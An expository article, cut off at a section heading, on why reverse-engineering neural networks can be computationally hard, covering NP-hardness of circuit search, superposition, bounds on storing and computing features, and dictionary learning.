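# The computational difficulty of reverse-engineering neural networks

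## What does reverse-engineering a network involve, and what makes a problem computationally hard?

Reverse-engineering a neural network means working out, from the numbers inside it, what it computes and how. Researchers who try this with modern AI systems call their field mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The numbers are set by a training procedure that people design, but nobody writes down what each number is for.

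Anyone with a copy of a neural network can look up every number in it, run it as often as they like, and change a part and run it again. No biologist has such access to a brain. Even so, there may not be enough time to explain the network, because some ways of getting an explanation from those numbers take more computing steps than any machine could perform. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, offers ways to tell when this happens.

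### A network of three neurons

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The activations of one layer form a vector.

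A complete network can be very small. This one has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, a hidden layer of two neurons, A and B, and an output neuron, C:

- A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- C = ReLU(A − 2B)

| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | C | C with B set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

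The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. We can fully reverse-engineer it by using its weights to explain this behavior. A counts the inputs that are on. B stays at zero unless both are on. C subtracts twice B from A, which cancels the count when both inputs are on.

Interpretability researchers would describe the same thing in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that a network represents and may use. The feature "both inputs are on" has its own neuron, B. The feature "exactly one input is on" has no hidden neuron of its own and corresponds to the combination A − 2B, a direction in the two-dimensional space of the hidden layer's activations. When one feature is spread over several neurons like this, its representation is called distributed. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated features, which makes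 it polysemantic. A layer may represent more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections among them, proposed as the mechanism of some behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by replacing activations in the network. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero or an average, and the last column of the table shows the results for B. Patching replaces the activation with the one the component had on another input. For example, if the network runs on (0, 0) but A is given its activation from (1, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1, so the difference between those two inputs reaches the output through A.

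A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour on the inputs in question. It is locally faithful if those inputs are a given finite set, and globally faithful if they are all possible inputs. The circuit made of A and C alone is locally faithful on the first three inputs but not globally faithful, because it gives the wrong output, 2, on the fourth. Single tests can also mislead. Ablating A on (1, 1) leaves the output at 0, so an experimenter who tried nothing else would conclude that A, the most active neuron in the network, plays no part.

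### Units, mechanism and check

Even this small example involves three tasks. The first is to find the units in which to explain the network. Individual neurons were enough for most of this explanation, but "exactly one input is on" was a combination of two neurons, and a layer allows infinitely many combinations. The second task is to find which units produce the behaviour. The third is to check the explanation on inputs other than those used to find it.

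These tasks can fail independently. Someone could have a perfect list of features and still not know which of them matter for a given output. A circuit that has passed every test so far may fail on the next input, as A and C did on the fourth. Checking a circuit on every possible input takes only four runs of the network when there are two binary inputs, but 2³⁰⁰ runs when there are 300.

### Many candidates, quick answer

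The same number arises in the search for circuits. Three neurons have eight subsets, and a person can test them all. Three hundred neurons have 2³⁰⁰ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is about twenty billion times the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. But as Ramaswamy (2019) points out in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, exponential growth in the number of candidates does not by itself make a problem intractable.

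A problem can have an enormous number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. The standard example is finding the shortest route on a map. Suppose a journey has 300 stages, with a choice of two towns at each stage, and roads from both towns of one stage to both towns of the next. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible routes, but a traveller can find the shortest by hand. Working stage by stage, the traveller writes down the length of the shortest route to each town. Two roads lead to each town in the next stage, so the traveller adds the length of each road to the figure for the town it comes from and keeps the smaller total. This takes about 600 comparisons.

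The method works because the best route to a town must include the best route to the town before it, so each comparison rules out an enormous number of routes that cannot be the best. Nobody knows a comparable rule for sets of neurons in general. Whether B is worth keeping in the three-neuron network depends on whether A is there to cancel, and in a network of 300 neurons, any of them could depend on one another in this way. Complexity theory tries to determine whether circuit search has some rule for discarding candidates.

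### Easy to check, hard to solve

Theorists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³ for n objects. The problems that have such algorithms make up the class P. With 300 objects, n² is 90,000. By contrast, if the running time grows exponentially as 2ⁿ, each additional object doubles the work.

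The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, called a clique. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than going through all the groups of 300.

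For other questions, a "no" answer is easy to check. One example is whether the circuit of A and C matches the full network on every input. The single input (1, 1) proves that it does not. If the circuit did match, no single input could prove it. Questions whose "no" answers have short proofs of this kind form the class coNP, and they are typically about whether something holds for every input.

Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction is a quick procedure for turning any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a solution to the second gives a solution to the first. For example, someone looking for 300 users of whom no two are friends could make a new list in which every pair of friends becomes strangers and every pair of strangers becomes friends. A clique of 300 users in the new list is a group of mutual strangers in the old one. A fast method for finding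 cliques would therefore also solve the strangers problem, so if the strangers problem has no fast method, the clique problem has none either.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. NP-complete problems include finding cliques, colouring a map with three colours, and satisfiability, which is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of NP-complete problems. They all reduce to one another, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all. Researchers can prove that a question about networks is hard by showing how to build a network from any instance of one of these problems, so that answering the question about the network solves the instance.

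Some questions about networks appear to be harder still. Suppose a lamp is wired to 100 switches through a complicated tangle, and the question is whether there is a way to set the first 50 so that the lamp stays on however someone else sets the other 50. Even a correct answer is difficult to check, because the other person has 2⁵⁰ options, or about a quadrillion. Theorists place questions of this form, a "there exists" followed by a "for all", at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes with P at the bottom and NP and coNP on the first level. "Is there a circuit of at most ten neurons that matches the network on every input?" has the same form.

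### Small parameters and bad cases

An NP-hard problem may still be manageable when some quantity in it stays small. For example, a firm with n employees might want to send k of them on leave so that no two people who have quarrelled are both at work. At least one person in each quarrelling pair must go, so a search can pick a pair, try removing each person in turn, and repeat this with another quarrelling pair still at work. After k departures there are at most 2ᵏ cases. When k = 10, there are at most 1,024 cases, each needing about one pass through the list of quarrels, and the size of the firm hardly matters. Such a problem is called fixed-parameter tractable, which means that its running time is some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of n.

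Finding cliques is different. A search for ten mutual friends among a million people has about 3 × 10⁵³ groups to consider. Some methods are faster than checking every group, but in all of them the power of n still grows with k. Problems at least as hard as this one, in the parameterised sense, are called W[1]-hard, and theorists believe that none of them is fixed-parameter tractable. This matters for interpretability because researchers hope that the circuits they look for are small. If finding a circuit were W[1]-hard in the circuit's size, small size alone would not make the search tractable.

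A fixed-parameter tractable problem can also still take very long to solve. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) gives an algorithm for a problem about logical formulas whose running time grows only linearly with the length of the formula, but doubly exponentially with the parameter k. If the unstated constant in the exponent is 1, the factor that depends on k is 65,536 for k = 4 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for k = 6.

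All these classifications concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no fast algorithm solves every instance (unless P equals NP), but most instances may still be easy. For example, if no Facebook user had more than 20 friends, checking the friend counts would be enough to rule out a clique of 300. Satisfiability is usually easy in practice. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that the algorithms are now so good that one rarely meets an instance one cannot solve without looking for one. The earlier survey *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* likewise credits better algorithms, machine learning and hardware with bringing many NP-hard problems within reach. No hardness theorem of this kind can establish whether trained networks resemble the easy instances or the hard ones, because that depends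 on the trained networks themselves.

### Is P different from NP?

Every hardness result of this kind rests on an assumption. Stephen Cook introduced the P versus NP problem in May 1971, and most researchers believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are easier to check than to solve. If P equaled NP, every problem in NP, in coNP and at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Results about W[1]-hardness need a somewhat stronger assumption, that some problems in W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable.

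P versus NP is still open after the run of AI-generated proofs in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, described it as an open question on 3 December 2026, and Fortnow advised readers in a post the same day not to expect AI to settle it soon.

In October OpenAI, followed by Anthropic, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability with three variables to a clause, requires time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithms have an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n. The two results caused some confusion, but P versus NP remains open because the algorithms do not run in polynomial time. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), they also bring nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the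 travelling salesman problem of finding a shortest tour, because translating those problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The refutation also does not help anyone solve a real formula. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. The W[1] assumption follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation removes one reason to believe the assumption, but it does not show that the assumption is false. Siam's paper, which appeared two weeks later, still uses W[1]-hardness as evidence that a problem is intractable.

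Then in November Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question that concerns formulas built from addition and multiplication. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but writes that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks a proof that settles P versus NP could arrive at any moment. His confidence that P differs from NP fell from 97% to 95% after the October refutation and rose to 96% after the November proofs.

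### From brains to artificial networks

People tried to understand the insides of neural networks long before anyone asked how much computation it would take. Barez and colleagues start their history in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular kinds of network could represent. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn distributed representations. In the 2010s researchers inspected individual neurons. They found edge detectors in the early layers of image networks, and neurons in text networks that track quotation marks or line length. Chris Olah and colleagues turned such findings into a research programme in 2020, treating a network as features joined into circuits. By mid-2024 other groups were extracting features automatically from models with billions of parameters.

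The question of how much computation reverse-engineering requires came from neuroscience. Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy, at the National Centre for Biological Sciences in Bangalore, imagined an experimenter who has a complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system and can record from, stimulate or silence any set of neurons. The animal performs a task, and a fixed test determines whether it has performed correctly. Ramaswamy asked how many experiments it would take to learn which neurons are responsible.

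Ramaswamy calls a set of neurons a degenerate circuit if the behaviour survives silencing all the other neurons, which is the same as a faithful circuit. Suppose the animal responds whenever neuron P fires, and also whenever Q and R fire together. Q and R then form a minimal circuit, because removing either one breaks it. P alone is the minimum circuit, because no smaller one exists. A vital set is one whose silencing is certain to abolish the behaviour, such as P and Q together in this example.

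Ramaswamy uses these definitions to pose six questions, three about circuits that are sufficient for a behaviour and three about neurons that are necessary for it. One is how to find a minimum circuit, and another is which neurons belong to every sufficient circuit. Each of the six has a reduction from a known NP-complete problem. Ramaswamy concludes that, unless P equals NP, no general method can always answer them with fewer than exponentially many experiments.

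If P differs from NP, no polynomial number of steps suffices, counting both the experiments and the computation that plans them. This does not mean the number of steps must be exponential, because growth faster than any polynomial can still be much slower than exponential. For a network of n = 300 neurons, a method that took 2^√n steps would need about 160,000, while one that took 2ⁿ would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Nobody has a subexponential method for these six questions, but the assumption that P differs from NP does not rule one out, and the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has made this distinction harder to ignore.

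The analysis also covers only the worst case, as Ramaswamy acknowledges. The proofs use simple circuits that map a stimulus to a response, and Ramaswamy thinks it natural to expect that circuits with more complex functions are at least as hard to understand. That is a guess about real brains and does not follow from the reductions.

The same paper makes a separate, practical argument. Most animals of interest have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives, so an experimenter running one experiment per second could not test every neuron even once within the animal's lifetime. Running the experiments ten times faster would change little.

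Artificial networks don't have that second limit, because they do not die and an experiment on one takes only a single run of a program. Many researchers in psychology, neuroscience and AI therefore hoped that studying these networks would be a quicker way to gain the understanding that is hard to get from brains. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, tested this hope, which they call folklore. They expressed the search for circuits in classic artificial networks as a set of formal problems and proved that even basic versions are infeasible in general, including when an approximate answer is enough.

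## How many features can share the same neurons?

In the three-neuron network, one important feature, "exactly one input is on", had no hidden neuron of its own. In a large layer, this could be true of many more features. If each feature had its own neuron, a layer of 300 neurons would have 300 features. Polysemantic neurons show that this one-to-one match often fails, but they do not show how many features the layer has.

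### Rotated axes and overlapping directions

In a layer of two neurons, feature 1 might lie along the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0, 1), so that each neuron's activation is the value of one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, which makes it polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, so measuring along the first gives the value of feature 1 without interference from feature 2, and a researcher only has to rotate the axes back to recover both features. The representation is distributed across the neurons, but it still holds only two features in two dimensions.

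A plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions, so a third feature's direction must overlap with at least one of the others. Measuring along one direction then also picks up part of any feature whose direction overlaps with it. Researchers call this interference.

For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the directions of the features, not by how single neurons respond. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. A decoder is any procedure that turns a layer's activations into estimates of the features' values.

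The survey also describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Even in these networks, the random weights at the start of training can cause several features to end up on the same neuron. So a count of polysemantic neurons is not evidence that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

### A network that learned to overlap its features

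Researchers had suspected superposition for some years before Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in a network small enough to inspect completely. They made artificial inputs with 20 features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained the network to compress the 20 values into 5 numbers and then reconstruct all 20, with a ReLU at the end. Errors on each feature counted 0.7 times as much as errors on the one before.

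When every feature was always active, the network kept the five most important ones and dropped the other fifteen. A version without the ReLU did the same, however often the features were active. But as the features became sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, the ReLU network began to store more than five. It first stored less important features in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and used more complicated arrangements as sparsity increased.

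In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that the networks people use in practice are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", in which every feature would have its own neuron. They expect superposition to carry over to real models but are much less certain that the geometric arrangements will.

### Two features in one number

In an opposite pair, two features f₁ and f₂ share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder can read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

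| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are right and the last is wrong. The scheme also works for features that take any non-negative value, as long as only one is active at a time. When both are active, for example with f₁ = 0.7 and f₂ = 0.2, then h = 0.5 and the decoder returns 0.5 and 0.

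Suppose each feature is on in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are on in one input out of 10,000, and the decoder then makes two mistakes. A network that used the whole dimension for f₁ and always output 0 for f₂ would make 100 mistakes in the same 10,000 inputs. Sharing the dimension leads to fewer mistakes whenever each feature is on less than half the time.

The ReLU is essential for reading the features accurately. A common measure of a decoder is the share of a feature's variance that it explains, which is 1 for perfect reading and 0 for always guessing the average. If each feature is on with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p) and the ReLU decoder's mean squared error is p². The decoder therefore explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 0.99 at 1% activity and approaches 1 as p falls. A linear decoder can only multiply h by a number and add a constant. Since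 f₁ and f₂ each contribute half of the variance of h, the best linear decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Interpretability researchers often look for a feature by training a linear decoder, called a probe, to detect it. Shi and colleagues point out that a poor score from a linear probe does not show that the feature is missing. Here both features are present, and a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly.

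No decoder can correct the last row of the table, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give h = 0. Three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart, have the same problem. A ReLU decoder can recover the exact value of any one of them when the other two are off, but if all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h = 0, just as when all three are off.

### How many neurons it takes to read features back

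Large layers can represent many more features than these examples suggest. A space of n dimensions holds at most n perpendicular directions, but if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, published in 1984. But the lemma concerns pairs of directions, and several features are usually active at once, so their interference can add up.

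Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many neurons are enough to store a given number of features. Suppose a layer of n neurons stores d features, of which at most k are active on any input, each with a value between −1 and 1. Each feature has a random direction and is read by measuring along that direction. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can disturb a reading by at most ε. About 4k² ln(d)/ε² neurons are enough for such a set of directions to exist.

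With a million features, ten of them active, and a permitted error of one half (small enough to tell on from off), this formula gives about 22,000 neurons. Increasing the total to a billion features raises this to about 33,000, while keeping a million features but doubling the number active to twenty raises it to about 88,000. The number of neurons needed therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total.

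Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of directions, random or otherwise, avoids much of the factor k², because any linear decoder needs on the order of (k²/log k) · log(d/k) neurons. Their proof uses a table with one row for each probe and one column for each feature, where each entry is the strength of that probe's response to that feature. For the probes to read the features accurately, the entries on the diagonal must be close to 1 and the others small. But the responses are computed from only n neurons, so the table's rank is at most n, which means that n of its rows determine all the others. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a low-rank table with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal.

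Garg and colleagues use Alon's result to show that every sufficiently large group of features contains two that interfere with each other. Turán's theorem, which concerns the number of edges in a graph, then implies that some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so an input that turns on exactly k features with same-sign responses makes the probe wrong by more than ε.

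The theorem requires d to be large compared with k. For ten active features and an error of one half, it applies only when there are at least 20,000 features. It also requires a single linear map to work for every combination of k active features. For on–off features, adding a bias and a ReLU after the map does not help. The ReLU was essential in the two-feature example, but that example measured the average error and accepted a wrong answer whenever both features were on, whereas Garg and colleagues allow no wrong answers.

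Linear reading requires far fewer neurons if the guarantee only has to hold for most inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that on the order of k log d neurons are enough when the set of active features is fixed in advance and reading them only has to succeed with high probability. Vompa argues that networks typically operate in this regime. A trained network does not need to handle the worst combination of features if that combination never occurs.

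A more sophisticated decoder can get a similar saving without giving up any inputs. It searches for the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activations. This form of sparse optimisation recovers every combination of k active features exactly with about k log(d/k) neurons. Going from 10 to 100 active features out of a million multiplies this figure by 8, while it multiplies the k² log d of the linear construction by 100. The method requires the feature directions as input, and they must have a suitable property, which random directions have with high probability. Researchers do not know the directions in a trained network, and finding them is a separate problem.

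The next layer of a network cannot run such an optimisation, because it applies its weights and activation function only once. A researcher with a good algorithm and the right directions could therefore recover information that the next layer cannot use in one step.

Garg and colleagues also show that the direction a feature adds to the activations when it is on can differ from the direction along which a probe should measure it. The only strict requirement is that each probe direction be nearly perpendicular to the directions that the other features add. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which each feature's two directions are almost perpendicular to each other, while all the features add almost the same direction to the activations. The phrase "the direction of this feature" is therefore ambiguous unless all the directions must have length close to 1, which rules out such cases.

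### Computing takes more room than storing

A layer of n neurons can take only n readings of the layer before it. If that earlier layer represents more than n features, the neurons cannot read each one out separately, so they have to compute any new features from the old ones while the old ones overlap.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, worked out what this requires for a simple operation, the logical AND, which neuron B in the three-neuron network computes on its two inputs. In their task, a network receives many on–off inputs, at most two of which are on at a time. For each of m pairs of inputs in an ordered list, the network must output whether both inputs are on.

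The lower bound comes from counting tasks. Different lists define different tasks, and a single architecture needs different weights for each one. The same m pairs can be listed in m! orders, so there are at least m! tasks, and the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs. This number grows on the order of m log m. A layer that connects n neurons to n neurons has n² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, the network needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons.

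Real networks make mistakes, and Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that are wrong on a fixed share of the inputs, as long as it is less than half. They choose a large set of tasks that differ from each other on many inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code, so that no single setting of the weights can stay within the allowed error on two of them. They count errors only over inputs that turn on a pair from the list, because over all pairs of inputs, a network that always output "no" could be right nearly every time.

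Storing the m answers takes only about log m neurons. Computing them takes exponentially more, but the difference is small until m is very large. With two features active, the formula for random directions gives about 900 neurons for storing a million features. The counting bound for computing a million ANDs, with one layer and 8 bits per weight, is about 1,500 neurons. For a trillion, the figures are about 1,800 and 2.2 million.

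For tasks of this kind, a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. According to Adler and Shavit, nobody had previously given a reason why the number should be less than exponential in n.

They also describe a network that almost reaches the limit, with about √m · log m neurons. It represents each input by a random set of neurons. Each AND on the list also has its own random set, called an output channel, and the network routes both of the AND's inputs there. With a bias of −1, a neuron in the channel becomes active if both inputs are on. The channels overlap, so some neurons also become active because of other ANDs. The network averages over each channel to dilute this stray activity, and a threshold removes the rest. Inputs that belong to very many ANDs would cause too much overlap, so the construction treats them separately. The final answers are exact,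 and further layers can build on them without accumulating errors.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a related task, computing the AND of every pair of d inputs. Using one neuron per pair would take about d²/2 neurons. Instead, they connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of inputs 3 and 8, a decoder averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

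Suppose inputs 3 and 20 are on and input 8 is off. Any neuron connected to all three will be active, even though 3 and 8 are not both on. But most of the neurons connected to 3 and 8 are not connected to 20, so they stay at zero and the average over the neurons shared by 3 and 8 is close to zero. The construction sets the connection probability so that every pair of inputs shares enough neurons to average over, while any third input is connected to only a small fraction of them.

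If each input arrives on its own line, the number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of log d. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √d. In deep networks the small reading errors would build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that correct them. A network with about d^(2/3) neurons per layer can then imitate a logical circuit with d gates per layer on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, provided few gates are active at once.

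### What the bounds leave out

The √d figure is compatible with Adler and Shavit's bound, even though there are about d²/2 pairs of inputs and √(m log m) with m = d²/2 comes to more than d/√2. Their counting argument shows that an architecture able to perform any task in a large family must have many weights, and that almost all of the tasks need a long description. Computing all the pairs in one fixed order is a single task, and one specialised function may need far fewer weights and a much shorter description. The count also depends heavily on the order of the outputs, and Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their bound is weaker if only the set of outputs matters.

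The upper bounds have a different weakness, which is that they hide large factors. In the version of Hänni and colleagues' construction with separate inputs, the width grows as the eighth power of log d. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂ d to the eighth power is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ when d is a million. Using one neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹ neurons, so sharing reduces the number by a factor of 20 at most, before counting the unstated constant and the permitted error. With 100,000 inputs, the same expression gives more than one neuron per pair. In Adler and Shavit's construction, allowing v inputs to be on together multiplies the number of neurons by about v · 2ᵛ · log d, and v · 2ᵛ is already 10,240 when v is 10.

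All of these savings rely on sparsity. Adler and Shavit mention that if a single layer could compute such ANDs in superposition without sparsity, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. That conjecture is about how fast a computer can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can read the AND of every pair of inputs from a wide enough untrained layer with random weights. So if a probe finds "the text is French and mentions a dog" in a layer, that alone does not show that training created this feature or that later layers use it. To show that later layers use it, a researcher has to intervene on the network and see whether its behaviour changes.

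### Do trained networks compute this way?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them. Elhage and colleagues had some early evidence that it can. They trained small networks to output the absolute values of more features than there were neurons, and found neurons that several features shared. A clear example has since proved difficult to find.

In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious solution is to compute 50 of the outputs perfectly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss (the measure of error that training minimises) than this solution, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

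Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network represented its inputs as random directions that were not quite perpendicular, and a bypass carried those inputs past the 50 neurons to the output, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as training a plain layer to output ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs. Much of the network's apparent success could come from fitting the Mx term.

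They tested this by changing M. With M set to zero, the network did no better than the obvious solution. When they trained a network with the mixture and then continued training without it, the advantage disappeared at once. With random mixtures, the advantage grew with the size of M up to a point. Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the full mechanism, though. The weights they built by hand from M alone reproduced the general pattern but not the full advantage. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single training runs.

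Stefan Heimersheim worked on both of these studies and then on a third, which reached the opposite result by changing the loss. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass, so that there was no mixture to exploit, and trained the network on the fourth power of each error instead of the square. An error of 1 counts as much as four errors of one half under the square, but as much as sixteen under the fourth power, so the new loss heavily penalizes ignoring a feature completely.

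With squared errors, the network still computed half of the 100 outputs and ignored the rest, but with errors raised to the fourth power, it computed all of them about equally well. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. But the outputs are on average only 81% as large as they should be. The network shrinks them because a smaller output leaks less into the others.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then reverse-engineered most of what the network had learned. Each feature activates a codeword of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. When they placed one feature's activation values on another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature's. So the choice of neurons identifies the feature, much as in the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues.

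Small trained networks can therefore compute in superposition, and whether they do depends on the loss. This does not show what happens in language models, which have many layers and train on yet another loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave the question open for deeper networks. A second kind of task provides some evidence. Adler and Shavit report that later work with Dan Alistarh found output channels in small networks trained by ordinary methods.

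### How long would a full explanation be?

The counting argument also limits how short an explanation can be. Adler and Shavit's proof applies to any string of bits from which the right answers can be worked out, whatever its format and whatever machine reads it. A written explanation is such a string if it is complete enough for a reader to predict the network's output on every input. So for almost all lists of a million ANDs, a complete explanation takes at least 18.5 million bits. As plain text at 8 bits per character, this is at least 2.3 million characters, or roughly 400,000 English words.

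For this reason, the number of neurons is a poor guide to how much there is to explain. A layer that connects 10,000 neurons to 10,000 others has 100 million weights. Ignoring constants, it can compute up to n²/log₂ n features, or about 7.5 million. Doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of weights and nearly quadruple the number of features. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of the number of features a network computes.

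The estimate applies to networks that use most of their capacity on unrelated things. The network with 50 neurons and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can describe most of what it does with a list of codewords and three numbers. A network built from this description has a loss only 1.13 times that of the trained one, compared with 28 times for the solution that ignores half the features. A generated list of codewords with little overlap works just as well, so even the original list is mostly unnecessary. The description is short because the network does the same simple thing 100 times. Language models have to store many separate facts, and there is no reason to expect that those can be described so briefly.

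An explanation in terms of features can also be much longer than the list of weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that when features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. Someone who knew all the features in two layers could calculate how strongly each feature in the first connects to each feature in the second. With ten million features in each layer, there would be 10¹⁴ connections. Olah and colleagues worry that large models will ultimately need billions of features, and a billion in each layer would give 10¹⁸. The connection strengths all follow from the original weights, so the longer list contains no extra information about the network.

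Many of the connections, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights, are side effects of the overlap and do nothing useful. Researchers cannot identify them by size alone, because some are large and some useful connections are small. The reliable tests are to change each connection and measure the effect on the loss, or to retrain all the connections, and Olah and colleagues consider both impractical for a whole large model. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced, because these weights affect the network's output and may be one cause of the adversarial examples that fool it.

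## How hard is it to find features that nobody has named?

Researchers can train a probe to detect a feature, such as "the text is in French", only if they have already thought of that feature. If a layer holds millions of features, nobody will have thought of most of them, and the only evidence for them is in the layer's activations. Sparse optimisation can recover many overlapping features from few neurons, but it requires the feature directions as input. Dictionary learning is a way to estimate those directions from the activations alone.

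### One equation, two unknowns

Suppose a researcher runs a network on many inputs and records the activation vector y of one layer each time. Dictionary learning assumes that each vector is roughly a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

y ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₘdₘ, where at most k of the values x₁, …, xₘ are not zero.

The m directions together form the dictionary, D, and the list of values for one input is its code, x. The task is to choose one dictionary, and a code for every input, so as to minimise

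Σ ‖y − Dx‖², with at most k nonzero values in each code.

The sum runs over all the inputs, and ‖y − Dx‖² adds up the squared errors on all the neurons. Researchers often replace the limit k with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in x. The resulting objective is easier to minimise, and the penalty pushes most of the values in x to zero.

A researcher who knew the codes could find the dictionary by ordinary linear regression, and one who knew the dictionary could look for the codes one input at a time. When both are unknown, most practical algorithms guess a dictionary, compute codes for it, use the codes to improve the dictionary, and repeat. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013) point out in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* that it is difficult to prove such algorithms work, because the first guess may be very far from the true dictionary.

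### Ten directions out of a thousand

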